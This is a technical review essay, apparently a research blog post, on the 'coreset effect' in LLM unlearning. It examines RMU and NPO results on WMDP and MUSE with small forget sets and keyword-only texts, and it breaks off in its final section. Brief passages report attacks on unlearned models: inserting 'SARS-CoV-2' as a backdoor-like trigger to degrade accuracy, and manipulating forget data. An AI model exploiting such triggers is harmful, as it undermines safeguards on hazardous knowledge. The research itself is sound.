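# The coreset effect in LLM unlearning benchmarks: forgetting with about 5% of the forget set

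## Unlearning, forget sets and the two benchmarks

In April 2025 Pal, Wang, Diffenderfer, Kailkhura and Liu reported that training a language model on a random 5% of the texts meant to remove a body of knowledge can work about as well as training on all of them. They found this on two popular benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE, and called it the coreset effect. They attributed it mainly to keywords in the texts and concluded that the benchmarks may be too easy.

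Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or text but keeps its other abilities. An author may want their novel removed, a private person may request the removal of their personal data under a data protection law such as the EU's GDPR, or a developer may want to remove knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous from a public chatbot.

In principle, the best way to make a model forget certain texts is to delete them from the training data and train a new model from scratch, so that the new model has never seen them. But this means repeating the whole training run for each new request. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that GDPR gives a company about 30 days per request, so two requests made a month apart would need two new models. Dangerous knowledge, such as some virology, is even harder to remove this way because nobody has a list of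 every page in the training data that taught it to the model. Researchers therefore settle for approximate methods, which briefly fine-tune the existing model.

### The objective and its two losses

An approximate method needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the texts that tell the method what to remove. The retain set holds other texts, which protect the model's general abilities during the process. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to make this sum small:

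L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The forget loss is high while the model still handles the forget texts normally. The retain loss rises when the model gets worse at the retain texts or merely behaves differently on them. The number λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Without the retain loss, unlearning usually does severe damage to the model's other abilities. When Lee and colleagues ran a popular forget loss on its own, the model could no longer reproduce anything from the forget set, but its score on questions about the retain set also fell to zero.

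The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on a text instead of lowering it as ordinary training does. The error has no upper limit, so the process has no natural end. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that the updates stay roughly the same size even after the model has forgotten the text, and the model drifts until it produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

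Their fix is Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO. It comes from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answer and treats every forget text as a worse one:

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the forget text y after the prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original, frozen model gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio starts at 0 and becomes negative as the text becomes less likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, E averages over the forget set, and β controls how soon the push to lower the text's probability weakens. As β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

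With β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the NPO loss on a single text starts at 20 · log 2, about 13.9, when the log-ratio is 0. It falls to about 6.3 at a log-ratio of −10 and about 0.13 at −50. The gradient, which drives the weight updates, shrinks too. Zhang and colleagues show that it equals the gradient of gradient ascent times a factor, which is 1, 0.54 and 0.013 at these three points. So NPO more or less stops training on a text once the model has forgotten it. Because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), a log-ratio of −50 over 500 tokens means that each token became only about 10% less likely on average.

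NPO contains only the forget half of the objective. Pal and colleagues add the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set as the retain half.

The other method in their experiments, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), ignores the model's output and works on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with these two losses:

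L_forget = E[ average over tokens t of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² ]

L_retain = E[ average over tokens t of ‖M_θ(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² ]

M_θ(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) is the activation at the same layer of the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector, drawn once at the start and then kept fixed, and c scales it. The forget loss therefore pushes the activation for every token of every forget text towards the same random point, which leaves later layers without useful information about the text. The retain loss keeps activations on harmless text where they were. For Zephyr-7B, the small open chat model used in most of this report's WMDP experiments, Li and colleagues apply the losses at layer 7 with c = 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200, and they update only layers 5 to 7.

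The direction is arbitrary. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards what a novice's might look like, but the team found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, regardless of their direction, and switched to a random vector.

### WMDP: removing hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing any of the latter. Li and colleagues apply unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that removing chemistry knowledge was worth the damage to a model's general ability.

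RMU never trains on the questions. Its forget set for biology consists of scientific papers from the PubMed database, including the papers the experts used to write the questions. Its forget set for cybersecurity consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which the team found by keyword search and then filtered with a language model. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but RMU did better with a retain set unlike the forget set.

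Coreset sizes are given as percentages of the forget set, so the size of that set matters. The forget corpora listed in the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* are a mix of papers and GitHub passages, with about 24,500 entries for biology and about 1,000 for cybersecurity. But the "full" forget set in the standard setup, which Pal and colleagues follow, is only the first 600 entries for each domain. (This number presumably comes from the shortest of the runs Li and colleagues tried, which were 150, 300 and 500 updates long, since 150 updates on four texts each use 600 texts.) The full set therefore covers 2.4% of the available biology texts and 60% of the cybersecurity ones. A 5% coreset is 30 texts per domain, which for biology is about one in 800 of the available texts.

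Pal and colleagues express the result as unlearning effectiveness (UE), which is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions. Random guessing among four answers gives 25% accuracy, so the target UE is 75%, and a higher UE doesn't mean more forgetting. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answers 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, a UE of 36.3%. RMU lowers this accuracy to 31.2%, a UE of 68.8%.

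A high UE alone is weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a model that could no longer answer anything would also score near 75%. The benchmark therefore also measures utility as accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Under RMU, Zephyr-7B's average MMLU accuracy falls only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, Li and colleagues found that scores on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU dropped sharply, including on introductory material that nobody wanted to remove.

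This setup was still in use in November 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested a new method on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, using RMU as the main baseline, Wikitext as the retain set and MMLU to measure utility.

### MUSE: removing books and news

The target in WMDP is a field of knowledge, which the forget texts sample, while the target in MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) is the forget texts themselves. MUSE has two parts, Books and News. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan wiki about it. The MUSE paper lists the Books forget set as 1.1 million tokens in one table and 3.3 million in another. In News, both sets are BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain.

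Lee and colleagues start from 7-billion-parameter models that had not seen these texts. They use LLaMA-2 for News and, for Books, a model called ICLM, whose training data left out Harry Potter. They fine-tune one copy of each model on the forget and retain sets together, and this is the copy that has to unlearn. They fine-tune a second copy on only the retain set, to show what perfect unlearning would look like. This approximates retraining from scratch without the forget set, and it is practical because it repeats only the fine-tuning. WMDP has no such reference model because the knowledge to be unlearned comes from the original training.

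The benchmark's name promises six criteria. Two of them concern very large or repeated removal requests, and Pal and colleagues report the other four:

- Verbatim memorization. The model gets the opening of a passage from the forget set and continues it. The score measures how far the continuation overlaps with the real one.
- Knowledge memorization. The model answers questions about the forget texts, which GPT-4 generated from excerpts. The score is the overlap with the correct answers.
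- Privacy leakage. This measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget texts had been in the training data.
- Utility. This is the knowledge score again, on questions about the retain set.

Privacy leakage is the odd one out, since neither high nor low is good. It rests on a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from the model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. Text that a model has trained on usually looks unsurprising to it. The attack compares the forget texts with similar texts that the model never saw, and an AUC score between 0 and 1 says how well the two groups separate, with 0.5 meaning not at all. Privacy leakage is then the relative difference from the retrained model:

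PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

A negative value means under-unlearning, where the forget texts still look like training data. A positive value means over-unlearning, because the forget texts look even less like training data than text the model never saw, which also makes them identifiable. Lee and colleagues accept values from −5% to 5%. On News, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47, so values can range from −100% to about +113%.

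The starting and reference scores from Lee and colleagues are these, in percent:

| Corpus | Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books | retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| News | before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News | retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |

The retrained models score above zero on memorization because a model can get some words of a continuation right, or guess an answer, without having been trained on the book. So a method that drives both memorization scores to 0 has overshot the reference, even though the benchmark counts lower as better. Before unlearning, ICLM can reproduce Harry Potter almost perfectly, while LLaMA-2 has memorized the news articles much less well.

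### Why not TOFU?

Pal and colleagues left out a third well-known benchmark, *TOFU* (2024), which has a model forget some of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Its main score, forget quality, is poorly suited to comparing forget-set sizes. For each question, *TOFU* computes a truth ratio, the probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a retrained model. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the two models, but it doesn't measure how much the unlearned model forgot.

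The p-value also depends heavily on how many questions the test uses. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation 2·exp(−n·D²), where n is the number of questions and D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With a gap of 0.2, forget quality is about 0.40 in the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, which has 40 questions. That is above the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues treat as meaningful forgetting. In the 10% task, with 400 questions, the same gap gives about 0.0000002. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the score also changes significantly depending on whether the original answers or paraphrases serve as the reference. UE and the MUSE scores have their own problems, but a two-point difference on them can at least be recognized as small.

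### Coresets and short training runs

The word "coreset" came to unlearning from work on choosing training data for image classifiers, where it means a small part of a dataset on which a classifier learns about as well as on the whole. The usual aim is to save computing time, and much of the work goes into picking the right examples, such as those that produce the largest weight updates. Pal and colleagues apply the idea to the forget set, calling a subset a coreset if unlearning with it scores about as well as unlearning with the full set. The coreset ratio is the coreset's size as a share of the full forget set.

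Whether a small subset is enough for unlearning depends on how long the training lasts, and unlearning runs are usually very short. With the full forget set, RMU on WMDP trains for one epoch, or one pass through the texts. NPO trains for 140 steps of four texts each, or 560 texts, which is 0.93 of an epoch. Runs on MUSE Books also last one epoch, and runs on MUSE News last ten.

Stopping early is meant to prevent collapse. In the smallest TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues saw gradient ascent reach its best forget quality at the sixth update and then collapse, and they found no pattern that predicted when to stop. NPO drifts much more slowly, but Lee and colleagues still cap their runs at ten epochs and stop sooner if utility falls below that of the retrained model.

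If the number of epochs stays the same, cutting the forget set to 5% also cuts the number of training steps to about 5%. At four texts per step, one epoch over 600 texts takes 150 steps, and one epoch over 30 texts takes seven or eight.

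## Experiments with smaller forget sets

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU and NPO on random subsets of each forget set and compared the results with unlearning on the full set. They used Zephyr-7B-beta on WMDP, ICLM-7B on MUSE Books and LLaMA2-7B on MUSE News. The coreset ratios were 1%, 5% and 10% on WMDP and 5% and 10% on MUSE. They drew five random subsets at each ratio. The ± figures below are standard deviations over those draws and measure how much the results vary with the choice of texts.

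### WMDP with 30 texts

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B has a utility (MMLU accuracy) of 58.48%. The other scores, also in percent, are:

| Domain and method | UE before | UE, full set | UE, random 5% | Utility, full set | Utility, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 35.35 | 69.46 | 72.03 ± 1.78 | 57.48 | 56.69 ± 0.44 |
| Biology, NPO | 35.35 | 74.11 | 72.47 ± 1.23 | 52.20 | 54.12 ± 0.56 |
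| Cybersecurity, RMU | 55.51 | 73.57 | 73.32 ± 0.79 | 57.85 | 57.89 ± 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 55.51 | 68.19 | 67.19 ± 4.17 | 56.79 | 57.23 ± 0.43 |

With RMU, unlearning on 30 biology texts lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions from 64.7% to 28.0%, and unlearning on all 600 lowers it to 30.5%, so the small subset does at least as well. The difference between the two scores is not good evidence that the subset works better, because Pal and colleagues give no standard deviation for the full-set runs and both scores are already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their full-set accuracy is within a point of the 31.2% that Li and colleagues reported, so the baseline looks sound.

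The largest loss of UE in the table is 1.6 points, for NPO on biology, where the subset also lowers MMLU accuracy less than the full forget set does. The cybersecurity results are weaker evidence than the biology ones because Zephyr-7B answers only 44.5% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning, which is less than 20 points above chance.

RMU still works at 1%, which is six texts per domain. NPO needs about 5%.

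### Fewer texts, the same amount of training

These results come with a condition: the small subsets need many more epochs. In their first experiment, with RMU on biology, Pal and colleagues followed UE as training went on. The subsets fell short at the default of one epoch, and the 1% subset took more than 70 epochs to catch up. For the main WMDP comparison they therefore raised the number of epochs as the subset shrank:

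| Coreset ratio | Texts | Epochs (RMU) | Sample passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 10% | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 1% | 6 | 100 | 600 |

NPO follows the same rule with 560 passes, from 0.93 epochs on the full set to 93.33 epochs on six texts. Every RMU run in the table makes 150 weight updates. A smaller forget set therefore reduces the data needed but not the amount of training, unlike in most work on coresets. This would help someone who has 30 relevant papers and can't find 600, but it wouldn't make unlearning faster for someone who already has the 600.

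The WMDP comparison is also fair because both models get the same number of updates. They differ only in whether those updates come from 600 texts seen once or 30 texts seen 20 times. As far as the benchmark can measure, repeating the 30 texts works as well as using all 600.

The training schedule is less consistent on MUSE. Pal and colleagues list one epoch for the full Books set and ten for the full News set, apparently for both methods. On both corpora, RMU runs for more epochs on smaller subsets, up to 200 for the 5% News subset, which keeps the total passes over examples equal to the full-set run. NPO gets fewer passes than its full-set run. On Books it runs for 7 epochs at 10% and 8 epochs at 5%, or 70% and 40% of the full-set passes. On News it runs for 5 and 12 epochs, or about 5% and 6%. The NPO runs on News therefore change both the amount of data and the amount of training, and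 their effects can't be separated from the scores alone.

### MUSE Books mostly fits the claim

The Books scores are below, with the retrained model as the reference. Memorization should be low, privacy leakage near 0 and utility high.

| Books | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.56 | 58.32 | −56.32 | 67.01 |
| Retrained | 14.30 | 28.90 | 0.00 | 74.50 |
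| RMU, full set | 5.38 | 18.72 | −16.98 | 40.34 |
| RMU, random 10% | 4.34 ± 1.40 | 23.86 ± 10.79 | −12.79 ± 4.86 | 56.67 ± 7.29 |
| RMU, random 5% | 4.01 ± 1.58 | 19.37 ± 6.75 | −18.61 ± 1.88 | 54.62 ± 5.54 |
| NPO, full set | 0.00 | 0.00 | −31.02 | 31.33 |
| NPO, random 10% | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −27.09 ± 2.22 | 29.12 ± 3.36 |
| NPO, random 5% | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.48 ± 0.56 | −8.97 ± 8.03 | 36.19 ± 1.35 |

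Verbatim memorization collapses in every run, whatever the subset size. Knowledge memorization also ends up below the retrained model's 28.90 on average in every run, so the 3.48 that remains after NPO at 5% is not a concern. Privacy leakage at 5% is about the same as with the full set for RMU and closer to zero for NPO. RMU also retains 14 to 16 points more utility with the subsets than with the full set.

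However, a coreset that matches full-set unlearning on Books only matches a method that removes much of what the model should have kept. On the full set, RMU lowers utility from 67.01 to 40.34 and NPO lowers it to 31.33, while the retrained model scores 74.50. Lee and colleagues got much the same result when they ran NPO with the same retain loss. It left no memorization, but privacy leakage was −30.8 and utility was only 22.8, so the damage isn't specific to one laboratory's setup.

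### MUSE News does not

| News | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| RMU, full set | 21.00 | 54.68 | 1.80 | 44.75 |
| RMU, random 10% | 29.97 ± 2.50 | 18.85 ± 21.99 | −38.87 ± 2.78 | 50.23 ± 1.67 |
| RMU, random 5% | 20.15 ± 7.50 | 12.95 ± 17.17 | −16.42 ± 18.70 | 40.93 ± 4.32 |
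| NPO, full set | 0.00 | 47.96 | 107.40 | 37.86 |
| NPO, random 10% | 20.54 ± 1.71 | 42.30 ± 1.26 | −99.58 ± 0.14 | 38.54 ± 0.61 |
| NPO, random 5% | 7.36 ± 0.79 | 34.28 ± 1.92 | −76.38 ± 7.46 | 32.75 ± 1.75 |

NPO on the full News set eliminates verbatim memorization, while the 10% subset leaves it at 20.54 and the 5% subset at 7.36. The 10% run is close to the retrained model's memorization score of 20.75 but fails the privacy test. Its privacy leakage is −99.58, about the same as before unlearning, so an outsider can still identify the forget articles almost perfectly. The full-set run also fails, but in the opposite direction, with a leakage of 107.40, close to the maximum possible over-unlearning.

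The scores suggest that the gap with the full set comes from too little training rather than too little data. The 5% subset has half as many texts as the 10% subset but does better on all three measures of forgetting, and it was trained for 12 epochs instead of 5. Longer runs might well have closed the gap, but they would probably have reduced utility further. The 10% run already lost as much utility as the full-set run while forgetting far less, and the 5% run lost more. The schedule may have been kept short to limit this loss.

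RMU is the cleaner test on News because its runs there use the same number of passes. The full-set run scores 21.00 on verbatim memorization, almost exactly the retrained model's score, and 1.80 on privacy leakage, within the 5% that Lee and colleagues accept. The 10% subset misses both by several standard deviations. It also keeps more utility than the full set, so it looks more like weaker unlearning than failed unlearning. The 5% subset recovers the verbatim score but not the privacy score, and loses more utility.

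Knowledge memorization with RMU on News is very hard to interpret. The averages of 18.85 and 12.95 look much better than the full set's 54.68, but their standard deviations are larger than the averages. Since the score can't go below zero, some draws must have ended up near zero while others kept a good part of the knowledge. A single run with one random subset could give either result. Pal and colleagues acknowledge the variance and say that choosing a coreset is not trivial in such cases, but they still count the News results as support for the effect at 5%. I don't think the privacy scores justify that. They call the effect "lossless", which is accurate to within about two points on WMDP, reasonable on Books, and true for only some of the metrics on News.

 

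### Choosing the texts instead of drawing them

Thirty carefully chosen texts might do even better than 30 random ones. Pal and colleagues tried three selection methods from earlier work, averaging two runs of each.

GRAND looks for the texts that pull hardest on the weights. It scores each text z by the size of the gradient it produces, averaged over the course of an unlearning run:

score(z) = average over steps t of ‖∇_θ [ L_forget(z; θ_t) + λ · L_retain(θ_t) ]‖

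Computing the scores alone takes ten epochs of unlearning, while the standard WMDP run lasts one. MODERATE sorts the texts into four clusters by their activations in the original model's penultimate layer. It then picks texts at a medium distance from the centre of their cluster, avoiding both the most typical texts and the outliers. MIN-K% PROB picks the texts that the model seems to have memorized best. For each text, it averages the log-probabilities of the 40% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text. MUSE's privacy test uses the same kind of score.

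On WMDP, using a selector instead of random choice helps little. At 5%, eleven of the twelve UE scores (three selectors, two methods, two domains) fall within one and a half standard deviations of the random average. The exception is GRAND with NPO on biology, which scores 75.19 against 72.47 ± 1.23 for random subsets. But at 10% the same combination scores 71.54, three points below random choice, so its advantage at 5% looks like luck. The selectors also have little room to improve on random subsets, which already come within three points of the 75% target in three of the four settings. With NPO on biology at 5%, the selectors have a more consistent advantage in MMLU accuracy, with all three keeping 1.5 to 2.4 points more than random subsets.

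On Books, the choice of texts mostly moves the model along a trade-off. With RMU at 5%, MODERATE leaves knowledge memorization at 7.08 and utility at 33.92. Random choice gives 19.37 and 54.62, GRAND 28.00 and 59.21, and MIN-K% PROB 37.48 and 67.76. The more the model remembers of the novels, the better it does on the fan wiki, which is hardly surprising given that both are about Harry Potter. (Pal and colleagues' text credits MODERATE with a utility gain of about 12% at the 10% ratio, but their own table has it at 33.44, below the full set's 40.34.)

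The privacy scores vary too much to rank the selectors. On Books, MIN-K% PROB with RMU gives −29.17 at 10% and −0.12 at 5%, while with NPO it gives −0.24 at 10% and −32.90 at 5%. An average of two runs can also be near zero because two large errors cancel. *EvoMU* (2026), which tests another unlearning method on MUSE, warns that the underlying membership test can vary a lot between random samples of data.

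### Selection affects what the model keeps

Careful selection helps more when the goal is to protect the rest of the model. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) builds on the observation that forget sets with widely scattered activations do more collateral damage. Its method removes outliers by repeatedly splitting the data at random values of random features and discarding the texts that end up alone after the fewest splits. The main tests removed 10% of the forget set and another removed up to 50%, much less than the 95% that a 5% coreset leaves out.

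Patil and colleagues tested UPCORE on Llama-3.1-8B with factual questions grouped by topic, and used a random subset of the same size as a control. On one of the two question sets, ten epochs of gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.997 to 0.018 with the full forget set, 0.011 with the random subset and 0.017 with UPCORE, so the models had forgotten about equally well. Utility fell from 0.433 to 0.182 with the full set and 0.211 with the random subset, but only to 0.350 with UPCORE. They also compared the methods over all epochs instead of at one chosen stopping point, and UPCORE still did best. The same kind of comparison would have helped with NPO on News.

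Their most useful result for the coreset effect is that forgetting spreads to questions on the same topic that were left out of unlearning. Gradient ascent on the random subset cut the overlap on these questions from 1.00 to 0.022, and NPO cut it to 0.206. This happened without careful selection of the subset.

*GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder task, in which the user has no forget set, only 10 or 20 examples of what the model should forget. The method must find the rest in a large mixed collection. It computes the average gradient of the examples, then adds texts one at a time, choosing each to cover a part of that gradient that the earlier picks missed. It builds the retain set from texts whose gradients still vary after the forget direction is removed. The tests used Harry Potter excerpts mixed with 15,000 general instructions, and WMDP biology questions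 mixed with 20,000 medical questions.

For each of four unlearning algorithms, forget quality averaged over two models and both datasets differed by at most 0.012 between GRACE and two rival selectors. (Forget quality here measures how little of the right answer remains, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is unrelated to TOFU's p-value.) Utility varied far more, ranging from 0.210 to 0.460 across selectors with one gradient-based algorithm on LLaMA 3.1 8B. Most of GRACE's benefit seems to come from the retain set. When Bushipaka and colleagues replaced GRACE's forget set with a rival's on the biology task, utility fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Replacing the retain set instead lowered it to 0.51.

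The agreement on forget quality is not very reassuring, because all the scores are between 0.95 and 1.00, which leaves hardly any room for a difference. The study also has neither a random subset nor the complete forget set as a baseline. With Qwen 2.5 3B, the rival method RASLIK found only 15.56% of the hidden Harry Potter excerpts. Including the ten examples it started from, about 24 of the 100 texts in its forget set were the right ones. Forget quality was still between 0.97 and 0.99, while utility dropped from 0.56 to between 0.09 and 0.32. A model that has lost most of its general ability will also fail to recite Harry Potter, so this score can't be used to distinguish targeted forgetting from general damage.

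Other recent work differs on how much the size and choice of the forget set matter. *DUET* (2026) found that a distillation method gave nearly the same results with 100, 200 and 500 samples, though GPT 5.1 wrote the additional samples. *RapidUn* (2025) found that every method it tested improved as the forget set grew from 10 to 80 examples. The task was to stop a model from responding to trigger phrases, and if the number of epochs stayed fixed, the larger sets also meant more training.

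*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that selection matters, because it compared sets of equal size (236 examples), each trained on for five epochs. Adding facts that support the target knowledge, instead of more examples of the original kind, raised the unlearning score by 0.033 to 0.167 across five methods on Qwen3.5-27B. Performance on nearby knowledge fell in every case. The gain was largest for NPO with a retain loss, which had the most room to improve because it started at 0.716, and it rose to 0.883.

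## Experiments on which parts of the text cause forgetting

Thirty randomly chosen papers can replace all 600 only if almost any small sample contains whatever makes the model forget. Pal and colleagues think the forgetting comes mainly from the technical vocabulary. In their closing discussion, they also suggest that the forget texts are so closely related that unlearning some of them unlearns the rest. These explanations overlap because related papers use the same words. No experiment so far has cleanly separated them.

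### Unlearning on keywords alone

To test the vocabulary explanation, Pal and colleagues gave the WMDP biology texts to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and prompted it to go through each text word by word and pick out everything related to chemistry, biology or disease. They then ran RMU for 300 epochs on these keywords alone, kept in their original order.

Unlearning on the keywords achieved most, but not all, of the UE of ordinary coresets across coreset ratios. The resulting model also broke down in a similar way. When Pal and colleagues gave it the beginning of a forget text, it kept repeating "were" and "and", while the models unlearned on whole texts produced stray symbols and fragments. RMU can therefore achieve most of its unlearning with text that has no grammar and contains no claims.

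However, the keyword version trained on its 30 texts for 15 times as many epochs as an ordinary 5% coreset, which gets 20. The deletions made each text much shorter, which offsets some of the extra training.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control. Pal and colleagues report no run on the words that o1 did not pick, although they could have used the copies of each text that their prompt returned with the keywords replaced by asterisks. They also report no run on unrelated text or on an equal number of randomly chosen words. Their result therefore shows that keywords are enough for most of the forgetting, but not that other words would have done worse.

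There are reasons to expect topic-specific words to cause more of the forgetting than ordinary words. RMU's retain loss keeps activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values, and words like "the" and "associated" are common there, so the forget and retain losses conflict on them. The name of an antibiotic is rarer in Wikipedia, so the losses conflict less on it. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses this kind of conflict to separate "forget-specific" words, such as names and dates, from "structural" ones, such as function words and punctuation. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also hypothesizes that only some words in a forget text are relevant to the target. But both papers mainly aim to avoid damage to the rest of the model, and training on a structural word might do such damage and still contribute to forgetting.

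The way unlearned models fail is better evidence that single words matter. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. This reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B by 19.0% after RMU, and by an average of 43.3% after six preference-based methods that included versions of NPO. The new answer is usually absurd, so it should have made most questions easier, if anything. With RMU, accuracy tended to fall further as c, the length of the random target vector, increased. The researchers compare the word to the trigger of a backdoor attack, which makes a model misbehave whenever a certain word appears.

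Ren et al. (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, found that common harmless words, not just technical terms, can become tied to forgetting if someone adds more of them to the forget data. A run on non-keywords might well have caused some forgetting too, so its absence matters more.

### Most keywords are missing from a 5% subset

Pal and colleagues also found that a random 5% of the forget set contains about 14% of the full set's keywords, averaged over three draws. They suggest that this higher-than-expected share helps explain why so few texts are enough. But words recur from paper to paper, so a small sample of almost any collection contains a larger share of its vocabulary than of its texts.

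The model never trains on the other 86% of the keywords, yet it does as badly on the hazardous questions as a model that trained on all the keywords. The missing keywords are probably the rarer ones, so the 14% in the subset should make up a larger share of the running text. But WMDP asks specialized questions, and some of them presumably depend on terms that a given set of 30 papers doesn't contain, so forgetting must spread to words outside the subset.

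This is plausible for RMU because it collapses the activations for all forget-set tokens to one random point, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates. (The paper's own method removes only the information those activations carry about the next token.) RMU updates only three layers, so the easiest solution may be to shift anything that looks like biology instead of learning a separate change for each term. That would also fit the sharp drop Li and colleagues saw on introductory virology questions. It is less clear why NPO, which has no common target, also works with 5% of the texts, and Pal and colleagues ran the keyword test only with RMU.

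### Masked and rewritten texts

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of texts the same but degraded their content. Changsheng Wang and Sijia Liu worked on both this paper and the coreset paper, and the main tests again use Zephyr-7B on WMDP.

One experiment masked randomly chosen tokens, from 0% to 90% of each text. RMU and NPO worked about as well as they did on unmasked text until roughly 30% of the tokens were masked, and noticeably worse beyond that. Random masking affects technical terms as often as other words, so masking 30% of the tokens also removes about 30% of the keyword occurrences.

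In another test, the model that was about to undergo unlearning first rewrote each forget text, with instructions to keep the meaning and improve the clarity. Wang and colleagues also tried rewriting with watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written. These are the results with RMU, in percent:

| Forget texts | Accuracy on hazardous questions | MMLU accuracy |
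|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30% masked | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten, watermark KGW | 31.3 | 56.9 |
| Rewritten, watermark SynthID | 32.2 | 56.8 |

All the altered texts come within two points of the originals. The models also fail on mostly the same questions. Wang and colleagues divided the number of questions that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong, and found an overlap of over 93% between each altered version and the original. If two models each missed about 68% of the questions independently, the overlap would be about 52%. The models may have lost the same knowledge, but they would also overlap this much if both defaulted to the same answer letter.

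Wang and colleagues then repeated the keyword test with the same prompt, using o3-mini instead of o1 and calling the selected words "salient tokens". RMU on these words alone worked about as well as on whole texts, whether the texts were original, masked, rewritten or watermarked. This result is somewhat stronger than that of Pal and colleagues, who still saw a gap between the two. It has the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues also didn't test unlearning on the words left out.

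Although the two papers share authors and a prompt, they explain the effect differently. Pal and colleagues attribute it to keywords, while Wang and colleagues conclude that "deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns" guide unlearning. Their rewriting test can't distinguish between these explanations, because rewriting kept the technical terms, with a 94.5% overlap in salient tokens between rewritten and original texts. The keyword tests can't either, because a language model can still infer what a text was about from a list of diseases and vaccine types, even though the list has no grammar.

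A better test would keep either the technical terms or the meaning and remove the other. If unlearning still worked after someone replaced every technical term with an everyday description, or translated the texts into another language, the meaning would be enough. If it worked just as well with the same terms in false or trivial sentences, or with the keywords of different papers mixed together, the terms would be enough. The strongest KGW watermark, which raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 37.6%, comes closest to such a test because it garbles the text, but it damages both the terms and the meaning.

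On MUSE Books, the privacy leakage score depends on the exact wording of the text used for unlearning. NPO trained only on paraphrases of the Harry Potter text reduced verbatim memorization from 99.80 to 0.06, so the model could no longer recite the original passages. But privacy leakage barely moved, from −57.50 to −53.43, while training on the original text brought it to −42.07. Wang and colleagues describe this as strong suppression of privacy leakage, which their results don't support. Paraphrases have less effect on this score because the membership test uses the original wording.

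### Generated texts on the right topic can fail

If only vocabulary or general meaning mattered, any text about the right subject should work as a forget set. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini generate forget sets from only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity". They found that whether such text works depends heavily on the model and the unlearning method.

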